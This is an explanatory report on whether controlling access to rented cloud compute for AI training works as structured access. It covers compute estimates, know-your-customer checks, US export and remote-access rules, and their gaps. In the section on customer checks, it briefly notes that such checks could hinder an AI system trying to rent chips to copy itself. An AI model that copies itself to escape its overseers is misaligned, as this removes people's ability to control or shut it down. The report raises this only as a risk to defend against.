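# Controlling access to cloud compute for AI training as a form of structured access

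## Structured access and rented computing power

Structured access lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) system without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the software on machines it controls. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, on terms that the developer sets and can later change. Chatbot websites work in roughly this way.

Making such a system takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which most developers rent. Compute providers are usually cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own data centres full of specialised AI chips. A provider keeps its chips when it rents them out, much as a developer keeps its model when it answers a request. The provider could therefore set terms on who may rent, how much and for what, or a government could require it to. Since 2023, governments and researchers have been working out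 whether and how providers should do this.

### Using a model without holding it

The term "structured access" comes from Shevlane's book chapter *Structured Access* (2022), where it means that a developer builds a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. What Shevlane calls "use controls" must prevent the user from causing harm with the system, whether deliberately or accidentally. "Modification and reproduction controls" must prevent the user from getting around those limits by modifying or reproducing the system. A developer needs both, because a user who can retrain the model can make it comply with prohibited requests.

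Developers can build use controls into the software or into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses can remove medical text from the training material, though the model may then answer harmless medical questions less well. It can also vet applicants and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses. OpenAI relied heavily on procedural controls when it opened its GPT-3 language models to outsiders in 2020. Approved users reached the models through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged sensitive cases one by one. Because every request passed through its own servers, OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off the people responsible.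 Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Once a developer publishes a model, users with a full copy can inspect it, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back if a dangerous use comes to light a year later. Publishing most of a model and holding back a part does not help much either. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had a complete, working model. Shevlane argues that this kind of know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones.

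A developer can also release nothing, which prevents misuse by outsiders but denies everyone else the benefits. Structured access is attractive because it keeps safe uses available.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 went from hosted access to open release in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), customers could at first reach the model through the company's website, applications and API. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that developers could now download, modify and run it themselves. Until then Moonshot could end a customer's use of K3 by closing an account, but afterwards the customer could keep using a downloaded copy.

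### Training, weights and inference

A language model is essentially a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. To train a model, the developer's software feeds it text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain what the model has learned.

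This first, large round of training is called pre-training, and it uses most of the compute needed to develop a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Developers then usually improve the model by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which typically takes far less compute. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips only calculate outputs. A single inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but Sastry and colleagues judge that inference takes up most AI compute because popular services handle so many requests.

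Someone who obtains the weights gets the product of the training run without paying for the run. With suitable chips and software, they can use and change the model without the developer's help. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes retraining the largest of them, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, to make it better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and the allocation of resources. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

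That change was benign, but the same freedom would let anyone holding the weights train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, which modification controls exist to prevent. The institute still needed computing power as well as the weights, though. It used a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips, in a system built for jobs of this size, and few organisations have such a machine to spare.

### What a customer rents, and what the provider sees

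Some companies, such as Meta and Google, are large enough to own the compute they use. Sastry and colleagues found that most AI developers rent compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market outside China in 2024. Developers rent mostly because of cost. A data centre for advanced AI may hold tens of thousands of AI chips, along with their power supply and cooling, and its owner can spread that expense over many customers.

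Computing power is usually rented as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets access over the internet to a cluster of servers, each with several AI chips, joined by a fast network. The customer installs its own software and loads its own data. It might train one large model, train several small ones, or run a finished model for the public, and it can switch between these uses without asking the provider. The provider maintains the buildings, hardware and network, and keeps customers' work separate. The customer is generally responsible for protecting its data and managing its staff's accounts.

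Access to a ready-made model through an API is a different product from rented computing power, even when the same cloud company sells both. The seller has chosen the model and written the code around it, and the customer supplies only the requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes sellers of ready-made models from its definition of a compute provider, but includes services flexible enough to let customers decide how to use the hardware.

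Heim and colleagues also looked at what providers know about their customers, drawing on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small companies.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Yes |
| Billing records | Type of hardware requested, hours of use | Yes |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
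| Measurements of individual servers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it |
| Content of the job | Code, data, training settings | Typically not, by design |

Providers gather most of this data to bill customers, find faults and catch fraud. A provider can therefore tell that a named company has kept a large cluster busy for two months. It cannot ordinarily read the company's code to learn whether the cluster was training a language model or simulating the weather. A developer that offers its model through an API can see much more easily how the model is used, because each request arrives on the developer's own servers in a form it can check.

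### How much compute a model takes

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the chips multiply by each weight and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight should change. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) uses the common assumption that this backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four. The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same count. It left out the attention step,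 in which a model relates tokens to one another, because that step typically took less than a tenth of the total computation in the models it covered.

The European Commission (2025) has since included the rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* as an option for companies that must estimate their training compute under the European Union's AI Act. In one of its worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

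That version of the formula is for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many of the largest models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) counts just the parameters active for each token. The choice matters a great deal for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that the Shenzhen institute retrained. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, gives it 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training:

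6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times the correct figure, and would wrongly put the model above a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even the correct figure is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that the multiplier is typically between 5 and 8, which would put DeepSeek's pre-training between 8.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The full total is higher because the estimate leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that DeepSeek did afterwards.

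Performing 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a little over three weeks at half their peak speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its examples. A provider would find it hard to overlook a customer using that many chips for that long.

Fine-tuning can take far less compute than pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same rule to fine-tuning, using the number of fine-tuning tokens instead of pre-training tokens. The Shenzhen team prepared about 10,000 examples for the last stage of its retraining. If each ran to 5,000 tokens (an assumed length) and the model went through them once, the stage would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is 660,000 times less than the pre-training, or roughly eight hours on one H100, although a model this large has to be spread over many chips to fit in memory. The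 institute's whole project used more compute, since it first trained the model on a larger body of specialist text.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token because the model has to write the text before it can learn from it. By the same paper's method, writing the text takes one forward pass and checking it against a reference copy of the model takes another, at two operations per parameter for each token. The training step takes six more, for a total of about ten.

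Inference needs only the forward pass, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs roughly 98 billion operations for each token it writes. It would have to write about 99 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, before inference had used as much compute as pre-training did, and a service with many millions of users can reach that total.

### From the model to the means of making it

A rental bill doesn't show either number in the rule of thumb, so a provider has to reason from how many chips a customer had and for how long. The provider does, however, control access to the chips, which a rule can withhold. Sastry and colleagues point out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a chip is a physical object whose owner can keep others from using it.

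Shevlane wrote about trained models and mentioned only in passing that the same principles could extend to the hardware and software used for training. But one of the chapter's comparisons already involves a means of production: some biological laboratories print DNA to order. Because a customer might want the DNA for a weapon, the laboratory has to screen each order before printing it. A compute provider also serves strangers with equipment that stays on its premises. Unlike the laboratory, which can read the sequence before printing it, the provider does not normally read the code it runs. Can it still set conditions on access to the means of making a model, like those a developer sets on using one?

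## Is renting compute a kind of structured access?

Renting out AI chips is structured access to the chips, which stay with the provider, but not to the models that customers train on them, because each customer leaves with the weights.

Shevlane mentioned training hardware only in passing, and others made the detailed proposals. In 2023 Microsoft called for "know your customer" (KYC) checks in AI development, like those banks use to establish who a client is and who owns it. Later that year Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out how cloud companies could apply such checks to anyone renting very large amounts of compute. They drew on bank regulation and responded to a gap in American export controls, which covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental.

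### Chips sold and chips rented

Several of Shevlane's controls on models carry over directly to compute. A model developer can cap each user's requests, vary access by type of user, and block people who break the rules. A compute provider can likewise cap each customer's chip-hours, which it already bills for, keep its largest clusters for customers it has checked, and end a rental.

In one respect, a compute provider has an easier job than a model developer. The developer has to let people use a model while keeping them from copying it, whereas someone can rent a chip for years without getting any closer to having one. Control over chips can also back up control over models. When a developer publishes its training code and data, other people can repeat the training and leave out the safety measures, as Shevlane points out, but they still need enough chips to do it.

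In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a 2023 submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan compared exported chips with rented ones on four points.

| What a government may want to control | Chips sold abroad | Chips rented through the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | First destination only, not resale | Yes, if providers check who their customers are |
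| Who uses the chips | Only at the point of sale | Yes, through repeated identity checks |
| What the chips are used for | No | Possibly, since providers see how much compute each customer uses |
| Changing the terms later | No | Yes, at any time |

A government that catches a buyer reselling chips can still impose sanctions. Chipmakers might also one day build restrictions into the hardware, which Heim and Egan describe as ongoing research. Some biologists have likewise called for manufacturers to put locks on what DNA printers can print, as the machines spread beyond a few laboratories.

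The table's entry on use is the weakest because Heim and Egan treat a project's size as a sign of possible risk, but size does not show what the project is for.

Egan and Heim used the comparison to argue against a blanket ban on Chinese access. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited American support for the remote use of controlled chips from China or Macau. Egan and Heim expected a ban to make American cloud companies lose customers and to push Chinese developers towards their own chips or cloud providers in other countries, leaving the US government with less information about what those developers were doing. They also thought a ban was unnecessary at that stage. A few exported chips can end up in a large Chinese cluster that the US government can't monitor or shut down, whereas rented chips can't be added to a customer's own cluster, and the provider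 can cut off access as soon as a danger becomes clear. They proposed that providers check the identity of customers above a high compute threshold, and refuse to supply that much compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

The US government has since taken a harder line than they recommended, though short of a complete ban. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to a restricted company. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another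 country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that level. At half their peak speed, they would need about ten months to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring protections on remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Egan and Heim wanted to treat rental differently from export because a provider can end a rental. BIS closed the gap between the two by controlling the supply of chips, requiring a licence to export or transfer the hardware that a data centre needs.

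### The customer leaves with the weights

Egan and Heim's case for waiting assumes that a provider can act in time. Closing an account stops the customer from training anything further, but the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded. If a run lasts three weeks, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training might on a large cluster, a provider that became suspicious in the fourth week would be too late. Closing the account in the second week might still leave the customer with a partly trained model, because developers save copies of the weights during training.

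The customer still needs chips to run the finished model, so a refusal has some effect. But training a large model takes many chips with very fast connections between them, while inference is easier to move and divide. Heim and Egan note that a developer can distribute copies of a model across several data centres, because each copy needs fast connections only within a small group of chips. A customer that has lost its training cluster can therefore look elsewhere for much smaller groups of chips to run its model.

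The provider also usually cannot see what the customer is making. It can ask customers about their plans, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers are hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Conditions on who may rent compute and how much they may rent are therefore much easier to enforce than conditions on what they use it for.

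Some training services avoid both problems. Shevlane expected developers to let users fine-tune models, but to vet each proposed change and keep the altered model on their own servers. This would be structured access in the full sense, because the user would get a model that suits its needs without holding the weights, and the developer could withdraw it later. The arrangement suits a customer that wants to adapt someone else's model, but a company training its own from scratch would have to hand over its code, its data and the finished model to the cloud provider.

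With ordinary rentals, then, a provider has to apply its conditions before the run or during it. Whether that is worth doing depends on four claims:

1. Developers need a great deal of compute to create dangerous capabilities.
2. They rent much of that compute.
3. Providers can tell the customers who matter from the rest.
4. Customers whom providers refuse have no good substitute.

Where one of these is false for some group of developers, controls on rented compute will do little about that group.

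### Compute and dangerous capabilities

More training compute typically produces a more capable model. Egan and Heim estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at the cloud prices of the time. They thought that fewer than a dozen organisations trained models at close to this scale.

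Egan and Heim acknowledge, however, that some specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing massive amounts of compute. They would leave such models to other safeguards, since a threshold low enough to catch them would burden many harmless customers and overwhelm the government with reports. Better algorithms cause a different problem by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and lowering it when necessary.

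Heim and Egan supported a starting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because it would exclude the models of 2023 and cover the next generation of large ones. DeepSeek pre-trained its largest V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on roughly a tenth of that, which suggests how far the threshold might have to fall.

Published weights are a harder problem, because others can fine-tune a released model without repeating its pre-training. Reviewing the threshold can't fix this, since a threshold low enough to cover small fine-tuning jobs would also cover almost everyone who rents AI chips. The claim is therefore strongest for unreleased capabilities that only the largest new models have. Controlling compute can delay the spread of these capabilities, but how long depends on how quickly algorithms improve and what the leading developers publish.

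### Who rents and who owns

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. It gives the totals as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Laboratory | Compute in use (median estimate) | 90% interval | Where it mostly comes from |
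|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent company, SpaceX |

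OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. By the median estimates, they account for 2.9 million of the laboratories' 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 48%. The intervals are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between their laboratories and other uses. Still, roughly half of the laboratories' compute is rented, and controls that apply only to rentals would not cover the rest.

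Companies may also move between the two groups. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Anthropic could probably afford them, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX has moved in the other direction and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

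Ownership of the world's AI chips is much more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, around three quarters of it in chips Google designed itself. A government that wanted to impose obligations on the owners of most of the world's AI compute would only have to deal with these five American companies.

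These figures do not measure how much compute is for rent. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI compiled them, and Google uses many of its chips for search, advertising and its own models. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute is probably used outside the leading laboratories, though their share may grow a great deal within a few years. For now, a provider looking for a dangerous training run has to find it among many other uses.

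Even so, controls on rentals may reach the developers governments know least about. Few companies own very large data centres, and those companies are well known. A new company, or a foreign one that cannot buy advanced chips, is more likely to rent, and governments would learn the most from identity checks on customers like these.

### Telling customers apart

Egan and Heim expected customers to fall into two groups, with most using far less compute than the threshold and a few far exceeding it from the start. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often built the cluster to order. If customers do split this way, a provider should need little investigation to notice one planning a record-breaking training run.

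Customers who want to avoid attention can make this harder by renting through a shell company, or by dividing a project among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. A large cluster may also be serving a finished model to the public instead of training a new one. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. Heim and Egan think that providers could often distinguish training from inference by the type of cluster and the pattern of its network traffic, without reading any code.

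The height of the threshold also matters. Egan and Heim's two groups are far apart when the threshold is tens of thousands of chips, but the remote-access rule sets it at the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which many more ordinary businesses will reach. Under the rule, a provider only has to determine which of them have a parent company in a restricted country, not which are training dangerous models. This is easier to determine but reveals little about what a customer is doing. The rule treats a Chinese carmaker and a Chinese AI laboratory with the same number of chips the same way.

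### Somewhere else to go

A customer that one provider turns away may find another. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that if the United States acted alone, customers would move to countries with fewer rules. Heim and Egan added that American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. Both papers recommended agreements with other countries with large data centres, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The remote-access rule depends less on such agreements because it covers advanced chips wherever they are and whoever owns the data centre. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that exporters now also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with US headquarters.

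A rule tied to American technology does not cover Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, and there are now many of these. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which cites figures from the market researcher IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, supplied 7% of the market through its chip unit T-Head. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

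Egan and Heim predicted roughly this outcome if Washington shut Chinese developers out, although the restrictions at work were mainly on chip sales, not cloud access. Domestic chips have not yet fully replaced Nvidia's. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips from one year to the next, while Huawei's rose by about half as much. These figures also count chips rather than computing power, so they do not show whether Huawei's chips can do the work of Nvidia's. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models even as domestic suppliers passed half of the Chinese market.

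Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia and Singapore, which also suggests that they cannot get equally good service at home for the same price. But fine-tuning can be done without foreign providers. The Shenzhen institute retrained DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, so a foreign provider's refusal would not have stopped it.

How well a refusal works therefore depends on the customer. A large Chinese technology company can use domestic chips and accept some loss of speed or scale. A small company in a country without a chip industry may have no alternative if the main providers all apply the same rules. Controls on rented compute are likely to work better on small companies like this than on large Chinese ones, which are the US government's main concern.

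### When the provider trains its own model

If Google DeepMind trains the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, on Google's own chips in a Google data centre, Google is not renting that compute to an outside customer.

A compute provider is usually defined as a company that lets others use its chips, so there is no provider when Google trains a model on its own. There is no contract, no outside company whose owners need checking, and no customer for Google to turn away. A law that applied only to rentals would not cover the training run, even though it might be the largest in the world.

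Google could treat DeepMind as an internal customer. It already has to divide its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud business, so it could record how much compute each training run used, probably more accurately than for an outside customer whose code it cannot see. It would also know who was requesting the compute. But the power to refuse a request is useful only if the provider is willing to use it, and here the same management would make the request and decide whether to approve it.

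Egan and Heim suggest defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies with enough in-house capacity to exceed the threshold. These companies would monitor their own use and keep records in case regulators wanted them. Egan and Heim think the US government would probably need new legal powers for this. The European Union instead requires developers to estimate the training compute of their models, whether they own or rent the chips. This gives regulators information, but they can't stop a training run unless they also have the power to forbid it.

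Structured access to models has the same gap. A developer that puts its model behind an API controls what outsiders do with it, but its own staff have the weights. Shevlane responds to the worry that this concentrates power by suggesting that governments could regulate decisions about access, or developers could hand those decisions to someone else. The same would have to happen with compute if the developer owns the chips.

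A single company can be both a provider and a customer of compute. Google trains models on its own chips, rents chips to Anthropic and rents others from SpaceX, which has a competing laboratory. If SpaceX ran identity checks on its customers, it would learn a little about the work Google runs on SpaceX's machines but nothing about Google's other work.

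## Screening customers

Before a cloud company opens an account, it usually asks for an email address and a payment method and confirms that both work. This account verification shows that someone can read the emails and pay the bill, but it reveals very little about who they are. A sanctions check compares the customer's name with government lists of people and organisations that the company may not serve. It catches a listed customer that gives its real name, but a new subsidiary with a different name will pass unless someone checks who owns it.

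In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider establishes who the customer is and who owns it, judges how risky it would be to serve, and keeps this information up to date for as long as the customer has an account. The US government has been trying since 2021 to extend this practice from banking to cloud computing, but by late 2026 it had done so only through conditions on chip exports.

### How a check works

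Egan and Heim listed checks that a provider might run on customers renting very large amounts of compute. These could apply, for example, when a start-up the provider has never heard of orders 5,000 AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule that has not taken effect, set out similar checks for foreign customers of any size.

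The provider first checks that the start-up exists. Egan and Heim suggest asking for proof of incorporation, a registered address, the names of directors and senior managers, and a tax number, and comparing the answers with government registers. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have collected fewer company documents but more information about the account. It would have recorded the source of payment, including the card or cryptocurrency wallet, the places where the customer would use the service, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in. It could verify the customer's identity with documents or in other ways, as long as it formed "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that this step could also hinder an AI system that tried to rent chips to copy itself, because the system would have trouble passing as a legal entity.

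The provider then looks for the start-up's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. Both documents count anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. If five investors hold 20% each, none meets the ownership test, and the provider has to find out which, if any, directs the company. Egan and Heim propose that the provider collect each beneficial owner's nationality, date and place of birth, home address and identity number.

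The provider can use this information to rate the customer's risk. In Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would define a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include an owner on a sanctions list, managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, or funding from an unclear source. A request for much more compute than it takes to train today's leading models would also count, so a well-known American laboratory could fit the profile.

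If a customer has a high risk rating, the provider carries out enhanced checks. It might ask what the start-up wants the chips for, who is funding it, and whether it will sublet any capacity and to whom. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that still doubted a company's identity would have gathered information about the individuals who signed for the account. Each provider would also have needed a written policy on when to refuse a customer, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and when to close the account.

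The proposal required the provider to keep the identity information, the evidence it relied on and its explanation of any discrepancies for two years after the account was closed or last used. Investigators who learned of an attack months later could then find out who had rented the servers.

Egan and Heim would also have providers tell the government about customers that match the high-risk profile. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Each year, they would also have had to certify that their checks were up to date and tell the Commerce Department about foreign customers they had been unable to identify.

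Finally, the provider has to renew its checks, because companies change hands and projects grow. The proposal would have required customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to re-verify customer information periodically. Egan and Heim also suggest monitoring how much compute each customer uses, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer crosses it. If the checks are still unfinished when the customer reaches the threshold, the provider would cut off access.

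### Lessons from banking

Egan and Heim propose that the US government set a compute threshold, starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Providers would check customers above the threshold, report the risky ones and keep records. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run and enforce the scheme, and American diplomats would encourage other countries to adopt matching rules.

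Much of the approach to screening cloud customers comes from laws against money laundering. American banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, assess risks, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces these duties. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short of them. Egan and Heim want a similar international body for compute.

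The banks' experience also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided larger sums across days or accounts, a practice called structuring. Cloud customers could divide their compute use in the same way. Egan and Heim recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations from the start and suggest financial rewards for employees who report them.

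Shell companies, which exist only on paper and can hide their owners, are a problem for banks as well as cloud providers. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the register is of little use for identifying who owns an American shell company.

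A bank can see a payment's amount, sender and recipient, and can report the payment itself as suspicious. A compute provider doesn't have a comparable view of a customer's work, so it has to rely much more on what it knows about the customer.

### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The first American attempt to make cloud providers screen their customers was aimed at foreign hackers and had little to do with AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving to other servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities.

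President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a single rule to implement both this order and the earlier one.

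Because of this history, the proposal covered different customers than Egan and Heim's scheme did. Identity checks applied to a foreign customer renting a single cheap server, whereas an American customer renting 50,000 AI chips only had to show that it and its owners were American. The amount of compute used in training mattered only for the separate reports on large models, and Commerce left the exact technical conditions for later. Egan and Heim had suggested combining light checks on everyone with thorough ones above a high threshold.

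The proposal would also have let the commerce secretary prohibit accounts, or set conditions on their use, for a foreign person who repeatedly used American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for people in a country where many did. Each measure would have lasted up to a year and could have been extended. Providers with a good programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

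Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. He left his own earlier order in place, so the basis for checking foreign customers' identities remained. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose text was collected in March 2025. A draft bill from January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have ordered Commerce to require the same identity checks, which suggests that the rule was still not in force.

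Export controls did not fill the gap because the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing services as exports, as Crowell & Moring explained in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill that the House passed that January would give the department clear authority to regulate remote access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version is too narrow because it covers only infrastructure as a service. A customer could avoid the controls by training on a managed platform, where the provider supplies more of the software.

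### Screening by the buyer of the chips

In January 2026 the Commerce Department required KYC without classing cloud services as exports, by making the checks a condition of chip sales. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) relaxed controls on sales to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Commerce previously refused licences for these sales by default. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions, several of which concern remote users.

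To sell H200s to a Chinese cloud company, an American exporter must obtain a description of the company's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and submit it to the US Commerce Department. The procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, organisations on the Entity List and others whom US rules bar from receiving the chips. The exporter must also name the intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau or any of six other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

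Another condition requires the exporter to verify that the cloud company will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless Commerce agrees. This will be hard to enforce where customers download their own weights.

The main weakness is that the Chinese cloud company does the screening. It may know its customers better than an American exporter could, but it has a commercial reason to accept them and may be unwilling to identify a military customer to the US government. Commerce says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but American officials will still find it harder to inspect a data centre in China than one in Virginia. The condition also covers only chips exported under these licences, so it does not apply to Chinese customers who rent chips in American data centres.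 The remote-access rule of November 2026 deals separately with Chinese companies' use of data centres elsewhere.

### Permission to report

A cloud provider that finds a suspicious customer may hesitate to tell the government. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, US law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the authorities. Reporting a customer is therefore legally risky, even if the provider believes a foreign adversary is misusing its service. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and fellow congressman John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries.

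The press release also quotes Moolenaar saying the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) described it as a KYC mandate. Both descriptions fit the U.S. House of Representatives' January draft, which gave Commerce 180 days to write mandatory rules. That draft would have made providers verify foreign customers and inform intelligence agencies about those linked to specified foreign entities. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) gives the introduced bill a narrower purpose, "to provide for exceptions for notifications" to the government.

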